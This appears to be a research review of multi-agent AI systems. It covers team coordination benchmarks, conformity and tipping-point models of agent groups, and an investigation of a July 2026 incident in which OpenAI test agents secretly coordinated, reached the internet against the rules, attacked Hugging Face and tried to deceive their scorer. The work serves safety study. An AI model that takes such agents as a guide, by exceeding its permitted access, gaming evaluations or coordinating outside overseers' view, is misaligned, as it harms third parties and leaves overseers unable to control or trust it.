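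The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory. The total number of tokens (pieces of text) was fixed, so the tokens that agents used to talk to each other were no longer available for reasoning.

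Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, since having agents debate slightly improved results on the office tasks, where a single agent already completed 63%, and adding a lead agent worsened results on the command-line tasks, where a single agent completed only 34%. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, although it correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of such cases.

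The results give fairly strong support to the patchwork hypothesis's claim that coordination affects what a group can do. With the same models and tools, changing only the group's structure raised success at web research from 21% to 35%. The results give less support to the idea that groups become generally capable, since only the financial tasks showed a large gain over a single agent.

Small teams may also be a poor guide to networks of thousands of agents. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and those built on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but token use doesn't measure success.

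### Why combining knowledge is difficult

There is a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do better on some tasks. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

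I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another, in bits. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. Single agents were the best or statistically tied with the best at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the team was clearly better, probably because working in steps helped it separate useful information from noise.

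The inequality applies only if one agent can see everything. In a patchwork, a second agent may have a database that the first cannot open. If C₁ and C₂ are what the two agents can see, then I(Y; C₁, C₂) ≥ I(Y; C₁), so together they may have information about Y that neither has alone. Tran and Kiela did not test this case, and Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools. Both studies therefore leave out much of what the financial report example depends on.

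Because these tests give single agents and groups equal budgets, they are also better at showing which arrangement is more efficient than at showing the most a group could do. When the budget in Tran and Kiela's tests rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent's average accuracy rose from 42% to 43%, while that of a team that chose among several independent answers rose from 33% to 42%, nearly matching the single agent.

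Average accuracy can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. In one comparison, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and a team answered 337. But the team's correct answers included 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. The team may have answered some of these correctly by luck, and the single agent might have done so on another attempt. Still, a team that is less accurate on average can do some things that a test of one agent would miss.

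Teams of agents with different knowledge do not always use it well. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four agents without assigned roles, let them discuss for four rounds and took a majority vote. On benchmarks where the members were different models, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. (A team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% falls short by 25%.) Telling the agents which of them was the expert did not solve the problem. They tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

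Pappu and colleagues also cite work by Li and colleagues on 65 tasks in which each agent holds a different piece of the necessary information. Leading models often failed to combine the pieces, much as people do. This counts against the patchwork hypothesis, at least for groups that organise themselves.

One advantage of compromise was that a team's performance hardly fell when Pappu and colleagues told one of its agents to sabotage it. But compromise could be a problem for oversight if the dissenting agent is a monitor that has correctly noticed something wrong.

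### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating peers 7.8 times and a lead agent with workers 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produce, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Separate agents failed 63% of the time on average and single agents 53%, so separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The error amplification measure also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

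The different structures did produce different mistakes. Lead agents that checked their workers' results cut the rate of one common error, forgetting information established earlier, from 24.1% for separate agents to 8.3%. Adding direct communication between the workers raised the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what from 1.8% with a lead agent alone to 12.4%.

This is fairly encouraging for overseers, because a lead agent that checks everything also gives people a convenient place to watch or stop the team. This structure did best on the financial tasks, where teams gained most. But debating peers did better at web research and office work, so owners would sometimes have a reason to choose a structure that is harder to supervise.

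### Will one strong model make the patchwork unnecessary?

Sceptics can accept that teams sometimes help and still expect better single models to remove the need for them, if extra agents help mainly when one agent is weak. Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on weaknesses that are disappearing, noting that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the length of task that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, completes half the time at 16 hours or more. Mixing models has not obviously helped either. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams under a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

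Tomašev and colleagues reply that the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and even if the best models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Drexler goes further, arguing that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" over a collection of services. That seems too strong, because someone who wants an open-ended job done with little supervision has good reason to prefer one general agent to a collection they must manage.

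The argument from cost works best when each job goes to a single specialist, because joint work is expensive. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a team with a lead agent achieved about a third as many successes per token as a single agent. A team of cheaper models would therefore save money only if its tokens cost less than a third as much and it succeeded as often as the team in the experiment. Cheaper models often fall short of that success rate on hard tasks.

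Specialised access is probably a better reason to expect patchworks to last. A hospital will not give another company's agent its patient records just because the agent is clever, but the hospital's own agent might answer the other agent's questions. Improving a single model does not remove this reason for agents to work together. Even where one model does displace the specialists, its owner may run thousands of copies, and copies can divide up work, as OpenAI's did in July. Tests of one copy could then understate what the group can do, even though the group is not a patchwork of specialists.

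### What the hypothesis predicts

If Tomašev and colleagues are right, teams whose members have different tools should solve tasks that no member solves alone even after many attempts, and the number of fields where this happens should grow. A test of this should give both the team and its individual members generous budgets, and include a single agent with all the tools. If that agent does as well as the team, the team's advantage comes from how people have distributed the tools, and an owner could remove that advantage by giving one agent all of them.

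If the larger claim is true, better coordination software should also improve results in several unrelated fields at once, even with the same models. An improvement only in financial analysis and similar work would fit the existing experiments but would not support the larger claim.

If the patchwork hypothesis is right, agents outside the laboratory will increasingly hire agents from other firms, and some will form lasting groups. Cheap specialists will also keep a large share of the work even as the best models fall in price. So far there is little sign of such a network among ordinary firms. Reid and colleagues found that few of the firms they consulted deliberately connect their agents. If connection costs keep falling and most firms still give whole jobs to one general agent, the hypothesis will look much less likely.

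## Can individually well-behaved agents tip into bad collective behaviour and stay there?

Experiments with language models since 2024 partly support the idea that interaction alone can lock individually well-behaved agents into a harmful pattern, without any agent gaining a new ability. Some groups of agents have tipping points and stay changed after a temporary push ends. But the agents in these experiments were giving opinions or choosing words, and there seems to be no published test of the same effect in agents doing ordinary work.

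In this research, "misaligned" means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it usually prefers, which need not be dangerous. For example, a group that usually prefers pizza is misaligned if it settles on pasta.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

Suppose a software firm has 50 agents, and before each release an agent decides whether to run a slow security check. It can see what each of the other 49 did last time. The group's opinion, m, measures how the agents divide:

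m = (number who run the check − number who skip it) / number of agents

The value of m is 1 if all the agents run the check, −1 if they all skip it, and 0 if they split evenly. If 35 run it and 15 skip it, m is 0.4.

For an agent with no preference of its own, the probability of running the check is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the agent's conformity strength. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and has a 50% chance of running the check. When 35 of the 50 agents run the check, that chance is 60% for an agent with β = 0.5 and 83% for one with β = 2.

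A group of such agents can reach lasting agreement only if β is above 1. If all the agents chose again, the group's new opinion would on average be tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. A slight lean of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.05 with β = 0.5 and grow to about 0.2 with β = 2. So when β is below 1, every lean fades and the group hovers around an even split. When β is above 1, a lean that arises by chance grows until the S-curve flattens enough that m = tanh(βm). The group is then split about 75 to 25 for β = 1.1, 93 to 7 for β = 1.5 and 98 to 2 for β = 2.

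Physicists use the same equations, called the Curie–Weiss model, for a magnet in which each atom lines up with the average of the others. The value β = 1 is a threshold but not a tipping point, because agreement appears gradually as β rises past 1 and fades if β falls back.

### Is there a largest group that can agree?

In *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured β for ten language models. They showed a model a list of "friends" with the opinion each one supported, then asked it to choose an opinion to support. The opinions were the meaningless letters k and z, swapped at random so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation, while agents running on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never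 did.

Models that scored higher on a test of language understanding tended to have a higher β, with a correlation of 0.75. For a given model, β tended to fall as the group grew. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia therefore define a critical group size as the number of agents at which β falls to 1 and agreement becomes unlikely. It was about 50 for Llama 3 70B. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo it was more than 1,000, the largest size tested, where β was still well above 1. They compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 personal relationships.

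Under the same paper's revised methods, complete agreement requires a higher β, about ½ ln N for a group of N agents. When everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). This equals 1/N at β = ½ ln N, so the group has about one dissenter at any time. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. The higher threshold matters little for control, because 970 of 1,000 agents skipping a security check is about as bad as all 1,000 skipping it.

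If there is a critical group size, adding agents would eventually break up a bad consensus, but this may apply only to older models. In the preprint *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, the independent researcher Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models and argues that the limit is one of perception. The condition β > 1 does not depend on group size, so a size limit can exist only if agents follow the majority less closely as the list gets longer. All six models followed a clear majority of 75 to 25 at every list length, but in some models the response to a narrow majority weakened as lists grew.

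Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly and had no critical size. A DeepSeek model, whose β stayed at about 1.9, also had no critical size. GPT-4o had a critical size of about 900 agents, but it disappeared when Itkin added the tally of opinions to the prompt.

One of Itkin's checks fits this explanation less well than he suggests. When GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, without having to choose one, it did about equally well at every group size. Itkin counts this as support, but it may mean that GPT-4o can read a long list and doesn't do so when asked for its own opinion, which would be a limit of attention more than of perception. The estimates are also unstable. Itkin puts the critical size at about 1,600 for Llama 3.3 70B, against the earlier estimate of 50 for Llama 3 70B, and warns that his method overestimates β in small groups.

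The direction of the evidence is clearer than the numbers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500. Conformity strength held steady or rose slightly with group size, while the agents' own preferences had less effect. These results give little reason to expect that a group of current models will be too large to conform.

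### When the majority beats the agents' own preference

Most agents are not indifferent between running a security check and skipping it. Adding a bias, h, to the formula gives

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h means that the agent prefers to run the check. It behaves as an unbiased agent would if the group's opinion were higher by h. For example, an agent with h = 0.2 in an evenly split group behaves like an unbiased agent in a group that favours the check 60 to 40. If β is 2 and the others are evenly split, an agent runs the check 69% of the time with h = 0.2 and 77% of the time with h = 0.3.

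These look like two mildly careful agents, and a test might not distinguish them. In a group, they can behave completely differently.

The group comes to rest where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If h is small and β is above 1, it can rest with nearly everyone running the check or with nearly everyone skipping it. As h grows, the second resting point disappears. The bias at which this happens, h_c, follows in four steps:

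1. Plot both sides of the equation against m. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-curve. The bad resting point vanishes when the curve only just touches the line, so that their slopes are equal there.
2. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at that point, the slope is β(1 − m²).
3. Setting β(1 − m²) = 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). The sign is negative because most agents are skipping the check.
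4. Undoing the tanh gives artanh(m) = β(m + h), or h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of m from step 3 gives the boundary:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same formula in their Methods. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.2 is below the boundary and 0.3 is above it.

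With a bias of 0.2, the group has a good resting point where 99% of agents run the check and a bad one where 94% skip it. The dividing line between them is at about 72% skipping. If 35 of the 50 agents start by skipping the check, the group tends to recover, but if 36 do, it tends to slide towards the bad resting point and stay there. With a bias of 0.3, the group returns to running the check even if all 50 agents start by skipping it.

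A group of 50 agents stuck in bad collective behaviour could eventually escape through a lucky run of choices, but the expected wait grows very quickly with the size of the group.

The boundary rises with β:

| Conformity strength (β) | Boundary (h_c) | How often an agent at the boundary runs the check when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
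| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety testing. Agents with β = 5 and a bias just below 0.61 would almost always run the check when their colleagues were evenly split, yet a group of them could stay stuck with about 95% skipping it. A tester would have to show an agent a large majority skipping the check to find the problem.

But conformity is useful in the good state. Agents with a bias of 0.2 would together run the check only about 60% of the time at β = 0.5, but can reach 99% at β = 2. An owner who trained agents to ignore one another would prevent a bad consensus but also lose this higher rate of checking.

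### What happened in groups of 50

De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to versions of Gemini and GPT-5 mini. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly on politics and social policy, with a few on topics such as cats or dogs. Each simulated group had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 under random names, and asked it to choose which of the two opinions to support. Agents had no memory of their earlier answers.

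The formula was a good fit for almost every combination of model and opinion pair. In one example, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The group always settled on self-identification when it started evenly split. When 35 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with the group supporting it and others with the group supporting self-identification. When 45 did, nearly every run ended with the group supporting biological sex classification. The same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting point. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its usual preference on the gender question, so the result depends on both the model and the subject.

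An opinion pair is in the risky region when β is above 1 and the bias is too weak to rule out the opposite consensus. This region contained more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with about 95% of agents on the side they would normally reject. The groups mostly stayed on that side when the formula placed the pair in the risky region and recovered when it did not.

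A group in the risky region usually settles on its normal preference if it starts from an even split, and it needs a push to end up on the other side. These percentages therefore do not mean that 60% of groups went wrong.

De Marzo and colleagues tried to shift the group's opinion by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their own. When they added 35 that supported "biological sex classification" to the 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the ordinary agents changed sides and kept their new position after the stubborn agents were withdrawn. On energy policy, 225 stubborn agents also shifted the group, but it returned to its usual preference once they had gone.

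In another test, De Marzo and colleagues changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The group switched sides at a different point on the way back than on the way out. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. A familiar example is bending a ruler until it snaps into the opposite curve. The agents had no memory, but each one saw a list of opinions that the stubborn agents had helped to create, and then added to it. De Marzo and colleagues also used the model to predict how many stubborn agents would tip a group, and the predictions were close to the results. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough.

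Recovery can be much easier than the word "irreversible" suggests. In the security example with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, the same equations imply that about 20 stubborn agents who skip the check would tip the 50 ordinary ones into skipping it too. Withdrawing those 20 would not restore the check, but adding three stubborn agents who always run it would, because the ordinary agents already lean towards running it. An overseer who notices the problem could therefore fix it easily, without retraining any agents.

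These experiments are good evidence that groups of language models can have tipping points, but weaker evidence about how common the risk is. When De Marzo and colleagues reworded the prompt in five ways, the S-curve persisted every time, but β and h shifted enough to move some opinion pairs into or out of the risky region. They also switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum where they could, whereas many deployed agents reason before acting. Reasoning could matter here, since asking a model to reason changed the collective result considerably in Itkin's simulated economy.

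A more basic objection is that changing sides on most of the 100 pairs is not bad behaviour. Thoughtful people disagree about them, and a group that changes its mind about school vouchers has not become dangerous. The study did not test whether a majority could persuade agents to falsify a record or help with an attack. Agents may resist such requests, as they did on the energy question, where their own preference was too strong to override. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, earlier studies found that agents tend to reject false claims, often because of safety filters.

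The dispute is therefore about whether safety training makes bias (h) grow faster than conformity (β). There is some reason for concern about conformity. In each of the three model families that De Marzo and colleagues compared, the larger model usually conformed more than the smaller one, though the difference was pronounced in only one family. Bias rose slightly with size in two families and fell substantially in the third.

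### Word games and group size

The idea of adding stubborn agents comes from research on committed minorities, small groups that stick to a new convention until the majority gives up the old one. Experiments with people suggest that a minority of about 20–30% is usually enough. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with language models in a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a word from a short list, gaining points if the words matched and losing points if they did not. The whole group settled on a shared word, even though each agent knew only its own recent rounds.

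Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always used a different word and looked for the smallest number of them that would overturn the majority. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent rounds succeeded again. They also found what they call collective bias, in which groups favour one word though their members start with no preference.

For most models, Ashery and colleagues gave the committed minority 30 rounds of play across the group. A measured critical mass may partly depend on such a time limit. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed minorities using simple rules rather than language models. Each ordinary agent copied the majority of its neighbours, while the committed agents moved around the network. In many configurations, even a small minority converted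 everyone given enough time, and greater mobility made this happen sooner. Slower tipping is better for people overseeing agents because it gives them longer to notice.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study how the number of agents affects the outcome. Their agents remembered up to five rounds, and they gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Across four models and eleven word pairs, they found that playing in a group could amplify an agent's initial preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. For example, a Llama 3.1 70B agent initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

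Chance mattered less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% at four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough when the choice was between "short" and "tall", but when Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White", chance could still affect the result in groups of up to about 10,000. In a few cases, large groups never agreed.

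That figure comes from a simulation of 10,000 agents, not a live run. An agent that remembers at most five rounds of a two-word game can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. In groups small enough to run live, the simulations closely matched the models' behaviour.

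This method also shows that the behaviour is emergent only in a limited sense. Flint and colleagues worked it out by prompting one model at a time with questions that included what other agents had supposedly done. It could not be worked out from an agent's first choice alone, which is what they mean by individual bias. The fits of β and h rest on the same kind of question. Tests of a single agent can therefore reveal these collective effects, but only if they include other agents' supposed actions.

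The naming game also gives agents points for matching, so conforming is the right strategy. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no such incentive but still followed the majority. Their result is therefore more surprising, and more relevant to agents that are supposed to use their own judgement.

### From opinions to agents at work

In both kinds of experiment, agents choose between two short answers. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue that two-option models can capture the essence of many important choices, but note that traditional models have mostly ignored opinions expressed at length in text. Agents doing real work read explanations, use tools and see only some of the other agents. Each of these differences could make tipping more or less likely.

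The most important factor may be what agents see of each other. Suppose that each of the 50 agents in the security example saw only five others, chosen at random each time, and responded to this short list as they would to a long one. Five random agents often misrepresent the group, so agents would follow the true majority less closely. The effective conformity strength near an even split would fall from 2 to about 1.3. With a bias of 0.2, the bad resting point would disappear, and a group that started with everyone skipping the check would recover. This suggests that showing each agent a small random sample of the others could be a simple safeguard for a firm that controls what its agents see. It would be less reliable if agents always saw the same few neighbours, because a cluster of agents could keep one another skipping the check.

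Tools give agents evidence that does not come from other agents. A coding agent can run a test and find out that the majority is wrong, which works like a strong bias towards the right answer. Such evidence should protect groups whose mistakes show up quickly. It will do less to stop agents skipping the security check, because skipping it looks harmless until someone breaks in.

Memory can slow changes in agents' behaviour. In the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, it reinforced whatever convention was already in place. Itkin found that earlier interactions combined had almost half as much influence on a DeepSeek agent's attitude as the latest one. A group of agents with long memories might take longer both to adopt a bad habit and to drop it.

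Most of these experiments used a single model in each group, but agents in a market may run on many. Mixing models helps only if it brings in agents that conform less. In a large group with no bias, whether the agents can agree depends on their average β. If half the agents have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the group can still agree. If the first half have β = 1.4 instead, the average is 0.95 and the group can't agree, even though that half could agree on its own. Models from different companies may also differ too little in their preferences, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across the 100 subjects.

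Recovery is harder to organise when the agents have several owners, because no one can reset the whole group or change what every agent sees. But one owner could still help. In the security example, a few agents that always ran the check would be enough to get the others running it again, and those few could all belong to the same firm.

The little evidence from agents doing real tasks is mixed. Agents in the AI Village searched for a contact list that did not exist, which resembles a shared belief outlasting its cause, but nobody measured whether they were following a majority. The teams studied by Pappu and colleagues compromised, which is a kind of conformity, but a saboteur hardly harmed them, so a stubborn minority does not always win.

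### Predictions for working agents

If the conformity model applies to agents doing real tasks, their choices should follow the S-curve. A firm could test this by asking one agent to prepare a release, showing it a record of how many of its 49 colleagues had skipped the security check, and varying that number. As the number increases, the probability that the agent skips the check should rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off. An agent that skips the check equally often whatever the number has a β of about zero, and groups of such agents should not tip through conformity.

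A firm could then add agents that always skip the check, withdraw them, and watch the remaining agents for several weeks. Groups whose measured bias is below h_c should keep skipping the check, and groups above h_c should start running it again. Hiding the agents' choices from one another should end the habit quickly in both cases. If it doesn't, something other than conformity is sustaining the habit, such as a changed instruction or a reward for speed.

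Groups should also be harder to tip when each agent sees a few random colleagues instead of all of them. Newer models should get stuck more often than older ones if they conform more strongly, unless training or reasoning has strengthened their own preferences by more. The most dangerous actions should be the hardest to spread through a group, because safety training gives agents the strongest bias against them. If agents with tools and memory kept returning to their usual behaviour soon after the stubborn agents left, even in tasks where they clearly followed the majority, the premise that bad collective behaviour can persist would lose most of its experimental support.

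## What have agents done when they coordinated without permission?

The best evidence about unsanctioned coordination among working agents comes from two detailed reports on the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

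The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

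### How the agents found each other

The behaviour began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet against the rules.

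On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline only after heavy traffic from the agents crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then set up a new store, which erased the old messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

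The agents had a new message board within two days. Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. It didn't know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Three hours after its message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

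The main events in July, in UTC, were:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent with the same task joins and starts assigning work |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent extracts data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others join in |
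| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents on the board stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
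| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The alert on 19 July came ten and a half days after the first message on the main board. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its own investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

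### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues found that most agents had a different motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They were reluctant to submit these flags because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

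OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to pass the nonexistent check by deception, and they attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find out how the check worked.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, based on those agents' reasoning, but did not check the labels closely. Of the 100, 97 were labeled as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The first was the main motive for about 60% and the second for about 30%. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which seems at best incomplete. Hiding the answers better would have removed only part of the reason for the attack.

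This mistake resembles the AI Village's four-day search for a contact list that did not exist. But agents in the OpenAI test could read the same paper themselves, so the false belief did not have to spread from one to another.

### Who gave the orders?

The agent that started the board handed its notes to the second agent with the same task. That agent had a much larger computing budget, and it sent hundreds of assignments and tried to keep agents from duplicating one another's work. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent.

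But it never commanded the whole group. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, and other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents chose their own work, and only 25 of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

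On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The group carried on after its main coordinators stopped, which suggests that shutting down the coordinators may not be enough to stop such a group. AI analysis of the records identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Activity then fell considerably, but many ordinary agents had stopped at the same time, so the drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered. The remaining agents went on to download some of Hugging Face's source code, and by 13 July another agent had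 become an important coordinator.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is that the group learned a detail of how the scorer worked. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never observe how the scorer treats that answer, but other agents can still be running then. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and one of these attempts revealed the detail.

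This supports the premise of joint capability in a way that the team benchmarks, with their equal budgets, could not. The agents at OpenAI gained something that a lone agent could not get from a larger budget, because the lone agent would still stop once it made its submission.

Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer they imagined. A lone agent that had worked out its flag and submitted it would have done better than the group.

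### Why did some agents risk their own tasks?

Much of the group's research depended on agents trying things that might crash their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete. An agent that valued only its own score should have refused, because even a 1% chance of passing would be worth more to it than information that only other agents could use.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Agents on the board called this being "poisoned". Others had almost used up their budgets. The agent that gave out the most assignments appointed recruiters to look for volunteers like these.

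Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would end its own chances, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told the first that it was poisoned anyway, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The first agent's written reasoning mentioned fairness and the value to the others, and it appears to have gone through with the experiment.

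However, the agent that had first suggested collecting information about the scorer later removed its own experiment, minutes before submitting. It had estimated the risk to its own task and decided that the group already had enough evidence.

Agents often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or "the collective", but these statements don't establish why they helped. OpenAI had trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such channels. On this explanation, what looks like self-sacrifice is a trained habit of teamwork, used where it wasn't wanted. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Whatever the cause, OpenAI scored each agent separately, and an overseer who expected this to keep agents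 from cooperating would have been wrong.

### Refusals that changed little

The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues checked on this point, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. One agent decided that another's activity was malicious and did not join in. A second agent had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen access.

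Refusal worked better when the group saw it. An agent that had gained access to someone's email account asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents could therefore stop one another, but they blocked a request for permission while the break-in continued.

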